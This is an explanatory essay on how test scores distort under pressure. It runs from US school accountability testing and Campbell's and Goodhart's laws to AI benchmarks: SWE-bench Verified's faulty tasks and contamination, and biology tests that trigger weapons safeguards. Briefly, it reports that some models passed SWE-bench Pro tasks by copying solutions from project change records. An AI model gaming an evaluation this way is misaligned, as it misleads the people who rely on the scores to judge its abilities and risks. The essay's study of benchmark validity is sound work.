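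There is also pressure to judge services by the results. The AEDC says its census is not meant for evaluating schools. The Australian Department of Education suggests in *Australian Early Development Census* that educators can use the data, with other sources, to find out how well early childhood programmes prepare children for school. But an area's result also reflects family income, migration and the teachers who did the rating, so a low score doesn't show that the local preschool is bad. Tying funding to the results could also distort the ratings. Teachers would have a reason to rate children harshly if low scores brought extra money, or generously if high scores protected a programme's funding, much as high stakes can inflate scores on school tests.

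## School tests used to judge schools and track progress

The organisers of Australia's census say it isn't meant for evaluating schools. American states, however, have evaluated schools using achievement tests, which measure what pupils have learned in subjects such as reading and mathematics. This has produced plenty of evidence about what happens to test scores when a school's future depends on them.

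### From a pupil's score to a sanction on a school

Tests for different purposes need different designs, as Shepard (2016) shows in *Evaluating test validity* by contrasting the needs of teachers and state officials. A teacher needs detailed results for each pupil on the topics the class has just covered, while state officials want results that span the year's curriculum and can accept less precision about any one child. According to Zumbo, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *National and International Educational Achievement Testing*, rankings of schools or countries need evidence at the school or country level, just as claims about neighbourhoods based on the EDI needed neighbourhood-level evidence.

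Carnoy, Loeb and Smith (2000) report that by the end of the 1990s, 40 US states were using test scores to hold schools accountable and 24 attached rewards or penalties to their tests. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 then made accountability testing national policy. States had to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school, and report how many were "proficient", meaning that they scored above a cut-off. Each school's share of proficient pupils had to meet a target that rose over time, reaching 100% in 2014. If a school with federal funding for poor pupils missed its targets two years running, it had to let pupils transfer elsewhere. If it kept missing them, it had to pay for tutoring, and eventually replace staff or hand over control of the school.

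The law therefore used two cut-offs, one for pupils and one for schools. States chose the first, and Schneider (2010) complains in *The Proficiency Delusion* that many set it so low that they counted large numbers of pupils without basic skills as proficient. The second was hardest on schools with a mixed intake, because every sizeable group of pupils, such as poor pupils or those from one ethnic group, had to meet the same target. Suppose a school has a 90% chance of meeting each target and the results are independent. It will meet both of two targets 81% of the time, but all of six targets only 53%. Kim and Sunderman (2005) used data from six states to argue in *Measuring academic proficiency under the No Child Left Behind Act* that the rules disadvantaged racially diverse and high-poverty schools.

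### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated his law in the mid-1970s, in a paper on how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more its use distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

Campbell's school example came from Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose, and an outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but not once they aimed at the scores themselves.

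The second part of the law is clearer in Campbell's example of police departments under pressure to solve more crimes. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. This distorted the crime statistics and changed how courts punished burglars. Campbell admitted most of his evidence was anecdotal.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the related point in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The National Research Council's *The Importance of Common Metrics for Advancing Social Science Theory and Research* (2011) reports an example from Geoff Mulgan, a former adviser to the British prime minister Tony Blair. In his example, a measure of the money supply becomes less useful as soon as it is an official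 target, because markets start to anticipate its movements.

Goodhart's law differs from Campbell's, though people often treat them as one. Goodhart's concerns a correlation and doesn't require anyone to cheat or do their job worse. Suppose vocabulary scores predict reading ability because children who read a lot pick up more words. If a school has its pupils memorise word lists, they really will know more words, but their scores will no longer predict reading as well, which is the effect Goodhart's law describes. If the school also cancels its library hour to make time for the lists, the test has damaged the teaching of reading, which is what worried Campbell.

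### An old test that pupils had not practised

Score inflation is a rise in test scores that is larger than the rise in learning they are supposed to represent. Suspicion of score inflation grew in the late 1980s, when John Cannell reported that almost every American state claimed to be above the national average. This was possible because the "average" came from a sample of pupils who had taken the test years earlier. Scores above it could mean that pupils had learned more since then, or only that they were better prepared for the test.

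Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that they had agreed not to name. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test (Test C) until 1986, then switched to a similar one (Test B). In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, whose teachers had no reason to prepare them for it.

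They reported results in grade equivalents, where 3.7 was the national midpoint for that time of year and each 0.1 represents a month of schooling. These are the mathematics results for the median school:

| Year and test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1986, Test C (the district's official test) | 4.25 |
| 1987, Test B (first year of the new test) | 3.7 |
| 1990, Test B (the district's official test) | 4.3 |
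| 1990, Test C (given by the researchers) | 3.8 |

On the old test, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind those in 1986 in mathematics, although the official results alone seemed to show a slump in 1987 followed by a recovery. When the researchers scored Test C against newer national norms, closer in date to those of Test B, the two tests differed by about six months in 1990. The most likely explanation is that teachers had prepared pupils for whichever test was in use, so the 1986 results were probably inflated too.

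Lack of effort probably wasn't a large factor in the children's results on the test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave other pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. Their scores differed from the official results by no more than a month of schooling. A change in the district's population couldn't explain the overall decline either, because the typical school's ethnic mix had barely changed.

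The second version of Test B also suggests that few pupils had memorised particular questions. Pupils seem to have learned to answer the kinds of question on Test B. An AI benchmark could overstate a model's ability in the same way, even if none of its questions were in the training data.

Koretz and colleagues also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but used different kinds of question, some open-ended. They adjusted for its difficulty using pupils in two other districts where Test B didn't have high stakes. Pupils in the original district scored 15 percentile points lower on the new test than on Test B in mathematics, and 7 points lower in reading.

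The evidence for reading was weaker overall. Among roughly 750 pupils who took both commercial tests in 1990, the median pupil did almost as well in reading on Test C as on Test B. Reading scores on Test B had hardly risen since 1987, so they may have been less inflated.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay critical of this research, objects that the evidence for score inflation is thin and that this study did not name its district or tests. The complaint is fair because outsiders can't check the results, which were also preliminary and covered a single grade. But the researchers could hardly have done the study without secrecy. Many districts refused to take part, and one withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk of being identified.

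### Texas and the national test

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal test given to a sample of American pupils. Researchers often use it as an audit test to check whether gains on another test of the same subject are real. An audit test has no consequences attached to its results. Trained administrators, rather than the pupils' own teachers, give the NAEP. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than would fit in one sitting. There are no results for individual schools, so a school gains little by preparing for it.

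In the 1990s, scores on the Texas state test, the TAAS, rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The state published the questions after each test, and the next year's questions were very similar in format and content.

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these gains with the state's NAEP results. To put both tests on one scale, they divided each change in average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to the gains in much of the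 rest of the country.

The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between black and white pupils. In fourth-grade reading, the gap on NAEP was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. The gap on the TAAS was about half as large and shrinking quickly.

Klein and colleagues say they don't know why the results differed, though they suspect narrow preparation for the TAAS. Texas pupils could also have made real progress on parts of the state curriculum that NAEP didn't test, but reading and mathematics in Texas seem unlikely to be different enough to explain so large a discrepancy. Pupils may try less hard on NAEP, but this would hardly affect the trend if their effort stayed about the same. A ceiling on the TAAS could explain part of the narrowing gap, because pupils who already had nearly full marks had little room to improve. It couldn't explain why gains were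 larger on the TAAS, since a ceiling makes gains look smaller.

In a smaller study in the same paper, about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took the TAAS and three other tests of science and mathematics. Individual pupils' TAAS scores had correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 with their scores on the other tests. School averages on the other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other, but only −0.07 to 0.21 with the TAAS averages. A school's TAAS average was therefore almost no guide to how the school would do on the other tests, although TAAS scores distinguished between individual pupils moderately well. With 20 schools, each of the low correlations could easily be wrong by 0.4, but would still be below 0.7. The schools weren't a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them.

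NAEP can show that a state's gains are inflated, but it has no results for individual schools, so it can't show which schools across Texas have inflated scores and which have really improved.

### How pass rates distort a trend

Klein and colleagues used averages partly because the percentage of pupils above a cut-off can be misleading. Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, argued that this percentage can distort trends, gaps and trends in gaps, even if the test is perfect and nobody has inflated the scores. A small improvement changes the pass rate a lot if many pupils are just below the cut-off, and very little if few are.

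Two groups of students might have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, with group A's average at the cut-off and group B's one standard deviation below it. The pass rate is Φ((average − cut-off) / standard deviation), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If both groups improve by 0.3 standard deviations, group A's pass rate rises from Φ(0), or 50%, to Φ(0.3), or 62%, and group B's rises from Φ(−1), or 16%, to Φ(−0.7), or 24%. The gap in pass rates widens although both groups improved equally.

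If the state had set the cut-off one standard deviation lower, the same scores would seem to show the gap narrowing:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Original cut-off:** group A | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| Group B | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| **Lower cut-off:** group A | 84.1% | 90.3% |
| Group B | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 34.1 | 28.5 |

The groups' averages differ by one standard deviation throughout. A meaningful trend requires a cut-off that stays fixed from year to year, as in the Australian census, but fixing the cut-off doesn't remove this distortion.

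Pass rates also give schools a reason to concentrate on pupils just below the cut-off. About 4% of group A starts within 0.1 standard deviations below the original cut-off. If teachers coached only those pupils and got them all just over it, the pass rate would rise by 4 percentage points, but the group's average would rise by only about 0.002 standard deviations. To get the same increase in the pass rate by improving everyone equally, the school would have to raise the average by 0.1 standard deviations, or 50 times as much.

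In one real case that Education Week (2008) describes, the share of proficient pupils rose by 3 percentage points in third grade and 9.5 in fifth grade. It fell by 0.9 points in eighth grade, even though the eighth-graders' average score rose.

Such reversals seem to be the exception. The Shanker Institute's *Proficiency Rates And Achievement Gaps* compared NAEP averages and proficiency rates for low-income pupils between 2009 and 2011, and found that the two moved in the same direction in 43 states. In six of the seven mismatches, one measure changed slightly while the other stayed flat. A pass rate usually shows whether scores are rising, but it is a poor guide to how much they have risen or whether an achievement gap is closing.

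The problem continued after Congress replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015 with a law that kept annual testing but gave states more say over the consequences. ECRA, an education research firm, has warned Illinois school boards that the state's new proficiency benchmarks produce differences in local proficiency rates unrelated to how well pupils or schools are doing.

### The reading decline of 1986

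NAEP has also had trouble measuring trends. Its 1986 reading results were substantially lower than those of 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds but slightly higher for 13-year-olds, according to *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988). The Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, found this so odd that it delayed the results by more than five months to look for a mistake.

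The US Department of Education appointed a panel of 15 experts to investigate. Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that the panel concluded that changes to the test and the way it was given had caused the drop. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had to answer more questions about their backgrounds, which may have hurt weaker pupils. The panel also suspected that the 1984 average for 17-year-olds had been unusually high, because tougher graduation rules might have led more struggling pupils to drop out before the test. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics. The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain it.

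To help settle the matter, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils in 1988 (Education Week, 1988). Statisticians call this a bridge study. If similar groups take two versions of a test in the same year, any difference between their average scores beyond chance must come from the test. If pupils averaged 285 on the old version and 278 on the new one, for example, the switch alone could explain a 7-point fall between years. The researchers running the American depression survey could have done the same when they replaced interviewers with computers.

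The resulting analysis confirmed that most of the decline was false. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that the likely cause was the use of old questions in a new context. Zwick (1992) also attributes part of the drop to changes in the order of the questions. The analysis still found a slight decline at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, followed by a recovery in 1988, and the researchers admitted that they did not fully understand the results. They concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended that NAEP use a new question for long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

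However, a test that never changes eventually falls behind what schools teach. Zwick describes this as a basic dilemma for NAEP, which has to keep up with new curricula and still measure change. NAEP's eventual solution was to run two series, one that stays almost the same and one that follows the curriculum.

Teachers and pupils soon get to know any question that a high-stakes test reuses. Texas wrote new questions for the TAAS each year and included some unpublished ones, which didn't count towards pupils' scores, to keep the difficulty consistent. Teachers could still drill pupils in the style of the questions, which hardly varied.

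### The case for holding schools to account

Supporters of accountability testing argue that teaching to a test is good if the test covers a broad range of worthwhile skills. Results for separate groups of pupils also expose failures that a school's average can hide. Klein and colleagues have doubts about the TAAS, but they still call large-scale testing an essential tool for monitoring pupils' progress.

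There is evidence of real gains too. Texas fourth-graders' mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, depending on ethnic group. These gains were substantially larger than those in the country as a whole. For comparison, an experiment in Tennessee found that smaller classes raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations. TAAS scores rose much more than NAEP scores, so real learning and score inflation probably both occurred.

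Another RAND study, which Viadero (2000) reported that summer, found above-average NAEP gains in Texas, North Carolina and Michigan. Klein and colleagues, who also worked at RAND, published their sceptical paper two weeks before that year's presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. The earlier study mainly compared states with each other, while Klein and colleagues examined whether gains on a state's own test also appeared on NAEP. Texas could therefore do well in the first comparison and badly in the second, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two reports as in direct conflict. The earlier study linked higher scores to smaller classes, better resources for teachers and preschool programmes, so it did not show that accountability caused the gains.

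The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob later estimated the effect of No Child Left Behind by comparing states where school accountability was new with states that already had it before the law. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by about 0.23 standard deviations. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, but none in fourth-grade reading.

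These gains may have come with losses in areas the tests didn't measure. Mulgan credits standardised tests with raising standards in mathematics and science, but says they drew attention away from motivation, resilience and social skills. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* describes early studies in which teachers who were judged on tests of simple skills spent no time on more advanced thinking.

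Klein and colleagues suggest using one set of tests for decisions about pupils and another for decisions about schools, which outsiders would give to samples of pupils. This would make it harder to prepare pupils for the tests used to judge schools. States would still need an audit test with no rewards or penalties attached. If they started paying schools for higher NAEP scores, teachers would have the same reason to prepare pupils for NAEP as they had for the TAAS.

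## SWE-bench Verified as a safety indicator and a coding leaderboard

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests whether AI models can fix real faults in software. Within two and a half years, OpenAI had used a version called SWE-bench Verified as evidence about dangerous abilities, AI companies had made it a standard score in their model launches, and OpenAI had told them to stop reporting it. Some of the benchmark's problems resemble those of the school tests, but others were there from the start.

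### How a task is built and graded

Most earlier coding benchmarks consisted of self-contained puzzles that a model could solve in a few lines of code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together, to make them more like a programmer's job. People report bugs there in "issues", and programmers submit fixes as "pull requests", often with tests that check the fix.

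Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each fix, and discarded any case where no test went from failing to passing or where the code wouldn't run properly. That left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to change the code without seeing the tests. A grading program then runs tests that failed before and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. The model solves the task only if all of these tests pass, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

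The best model in the original experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the issues. Jimenez and colleagues saw little sign of memorisation, since most models did about as well on issues from 2023 as on older ones, but scores below 5% were too low for this comparison to be very informative. They noted that researchers could guard against memorisation by adding issues more recent than a model's training data. They also warned that code that passes its tests can still be less thorough or readable than code written by a person.

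### A bug-fixing score as evidence of autonomy

OpenAI's interest in the benchmark came partly from its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which had a risk category called model autonomy. Autonomy could help people run harmful schemes on a large scale and evade attempts to stop them, and a model would need it to copy itself elsewhere or improve itself. The category had four levels, from Low to Critical. A model reached Medium if it could reliably carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server, or if it could complete well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial codebase. It reached High if it could do open-ended machine-learning work on a real codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement.

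SWE-bench was relevant to the coding half of the Medium definition. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as one of several evaluations for that level, covering only a narrow part of it. A good score was evidence of competent programming, but not of an ability to acquire resources. The announcement gave no score at which a model would count as Medium, and OpenAI's rules let it release any model that it still rated Medium or lower after adding safeguards. The benchmark was therefore only an early sign that a model was moving up the scale, not a cut-off that triggered protections.

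A safety indicator is most dangerous when it makes models look weaker than they are, and OpenAI found that SWE-bench did this. In one task, models had to deal with a setting that a program ignored. To pass, they had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the models couldn't see.

OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any of them excluded it. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set was somewhat easier overall, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible tasks.

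The score also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that helps it find files, run code and try again. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

### The end of the Medium level

In January 2025, OpenAI gave o3-mini a "Medium" rating for autonomy, citing better coding and research engineering. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, although it still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research.

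Three months later, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its April 2025 framework because they had played no operational part in its work. It also split up the model autonomy category. AI self-improvement became its own category, with High and Critical thresholds. Long-range autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate became research topics, on the grounds that OpenAI didn't yet understand those dangers well enough to set thresholds.

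Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable protections. The change was smaller than this suggests because the old rule applied to a model's risk rating after safeguards.

SWE-bench Verified fits the new self-improvement category less well than it fitted the old one. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI estimates that fewer than a tenth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced programmer more than an hour, and in each task someone else has already described the problem. Automated test scores also no longer decide whether a model has reached a level. OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores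 that suggest a model may have reached a level, and then weighs all the evidence. It concluded that OpenAI o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under these rules, were below High in every category.

### The standard coding score

By then, SWE-bench Verified had a second use. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it a standard metric in the launches of leading models, where it was used to compare a model's coding ability with its rivals' rather than to assess whether the model might be dangerous. This gave developers a reason to want high scores, which is the kind of pressure Campbell's law describes.

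The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement in February 2026. Because the benchmark has only 500 tasks, each score has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

Changes in the scaffold can distort the trend too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the research group significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 and runs only 484 of the 500 tasks. A model tested after the upgrade might score higher than an older one only because of the new scaffold, much as changes to the NAEP reading test produced an apparent decline in 1986.

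### What the 2026 audit found

OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It picked out the problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. There were 138 of these, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited | Number of problems |
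|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the task doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned. A model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had given its function a different name. In another, the tests checked for three bugs that the original programmer had fixed at once, but the description given to the model covered only one of them.

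OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, but it had chosen problems that o3 often failed, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Selecting problems by o3's failures was also a poor way to find the opposite fault, tests so lax that they accept a wrong solution.

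The audit also looked for contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to elicit details from each model. For the strongest examples, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude repeated a programmer's comment word for word.

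This is good evidence that the models' training data included some of the tasks. The projects are public and companies train their models on public code, so the overlap isn't evidence of cheating. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many tasks each model had memorised or how many points this added to its score.

There are hints that the effect was not trivial. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, though earlier models may have solved some of them too. One of the tasks required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project in question, had introduced such a setting around version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered that too, so it can be hard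 to separate memorised answers from useful knowledge.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and that the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

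### Faulty tests, memorised answers and saturation

A hypothetical example shows how faulty tasks and memorization can distort the ranking. Suppose that 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge and the other 418 are fair. Model A solves 90% of the fair tasks and none of the faulty ones, so it scores 75.2%. Model B is equally skilled but has memorized enough to pass 31 of the faulty tasks, so it scores 81.4%. Model C has not memorized any solutions but solves 99% of the fair tasks, so it scores 82.8%. On the leaderboard, B looks almost as good as C and much better than A.

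Faulty tests lower scores, and in a safety evaluation a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high. They do little to distort a trend until the best models have solved nearly all the other problems, at which point progress seems to stop. In the example, this happens at a score of 83.6%.

Memorised answers raise scores, so in a safety test they make a false alarm more likely. They are a bigger problem for a leaderboard, because companies train on different data and one model may have memorised many more answers than another.

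Saturation would make it hard for a leaderboard to rank the best models, even if every test were fair and no answers had leaked. It would have mattered little for OpenAI's Medium level, because checking whether a model can do well-specified coding doesn't require knowing which of two excellent models does it better.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest achievable score. If the scores are close together but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. The distinction can be hard to make for SWE-bench Verified. If its top models cluster at about 81%, the benchmark looks stagnant if the ceiling is 100%, but saturated if faulty tests lower the ceiling to about 84%.

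Akhtar and colleagues analysed 60 text benchmarks, including the original SWE-bench. For each benchmark, they divided the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the gap's standard error to get R, then calculated a saturation index, exp(−R²). An index near 1 means chance could easily explain the gap. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gave an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high.

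That total needs some caution. The index measures only how close the top models are to each other, so a benchmark can also score as saturated when progress has stalled. One benchmark scored 0.99 although its leaders were at about 79%. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers also used the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself, so MATH-500's 500 questions count as about 22. With all 500, its index would be 0.14, which they class as low. Using full question counts across the sample would move 82% of benchmarks to a different one of the five bands, although their order would stay much the same. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are.

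Saturation was most consistently linked to a benchmark's age and to having few questions. The link with the number of questions is partly built into the index, because fewer questions mean a larger standard error. The link with age was modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and chance could explain the difference. The link with age was clearer when the researchers considered all the properties together.

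Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if privacy made no difference, there would be about a one in 14 chance that none of those four were saturated. The finding is also about saturation rather than memorisation. Hiding the questions can stop a model from learning the answers, but a benchmark can still saturate because models get better at the task, which is what it was meant to measure.

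### What a score can still support

A model that fails most SWE-bench Verified tasks with a good scaffold is unlikely to manage longer engineering work unaided, so the benchmark can still serve as a rule-out evaluation for smaller models. It can't rule out much for the leading models because they pass most of the tasks.

Large differences are meaningful too. The best score in early 2026 was nearly 48 points above GPT-4o's in 2024. Better scaffolds and memorised answers probably account for part of that gain. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of it, because OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks already. Claude 2's 1.96% doesn't belong on the same trend line, since that model attempted the unscreened tasks and couldn't run code or try again.

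Researchers can also use the benchmark to compare two scaffolds that run the same model. Whatever the model has memorised is the same in both cases, so a clear difference probably comes from the scaffold. A gap of two or three points between leading models from different companies is much harder to interpret, since it could come from skill, memorisation or luck.

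## Biology tests used as triggers for weapons safeguards

Biology tests have had more direct consequences than SWE-bench Verified. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have put filters between their best models and people asking about dangerous biology, partly because of results on these tests. Many of the tests measure knowledge, and nobody has established the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

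### Low scores as a reason to release a model

For a few years, AI companies could defend releasing a model on the grounds that it was bad at biology, an argument that works only while models keep failing biology tests. Companies rarely made this rule-out argument openly, but Lawrence Chan of METR describes it in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

Models soon stopped failing these tests. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access. Once models do this well, as Transformer points out, a company needs another argument that they are safe.

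SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in 2025. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover knowledge that is important for competent laboratory work and hard to find by searching the web. The VCT is closer to a common standard than most biology tests because the Frontier Model Forum shares it among the major AI companies.

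Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio matched the questions to their specialities. This score is low partly because each question contains several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one and no false ones. If a question had five statements and an expert judged each correctly 74% of the time, independently, the expert would get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions right. A model that scored 57% would be judging just under 90% of the statements correctly, which is still better than the expert, but by a smaller margin than in the overall scores.

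Anthropic treats a model as having reached the test's threshold if it matches the experts' 22.1%. Its models passed that mark long ago:

| | Score on the VCT |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 57.4% |

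The test has 322 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 5 points. The difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is therefore negligible, while Mythos Preview's 9-point lead is probably real. Anthropic tests several versions of each model, including some without safeguards so that refusals don't lower the score, and reports the best result. Reporting the best result makes sense for a safety test, but it slightly overstates each model's ability on a chart of progress.

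### The thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, defines the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons as of that April. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

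Before February 2026, Anthropic used other names for its thresholds. The old ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) threshold was much like CB-1, and the next level up, CBRN-4, concerned help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry resembles CB-1. A model reaches it if it can give novices with some relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic compares its models with the tools of 2023. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat.

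In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use estimates of expected harm to turn these verbal thresholds into common numerical limits, but found too little evidence to set one for biology. They also complain that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### "Crossed" and "not ruled out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had not established that the model could help a novice build a weapon, but its *System card* (2025) reports that the company had been unable to rule this out.

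One reason was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without it.

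OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools, as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

Later decisions about Anthropic's models went as follows:

| Model | Lower threshold (known weapons) | Upper threshold (state programmes, later novel weapons) |
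|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | ASL-3 safeguards applied | Judged not crossed, but less clearly than Anthropic would have liked |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | ASL-3 safeguards applied | Judged not crossed |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Hard to be confident, safeguards applied | Judged not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Treated as crossed | Judged not crossed, but much less clearly than before |
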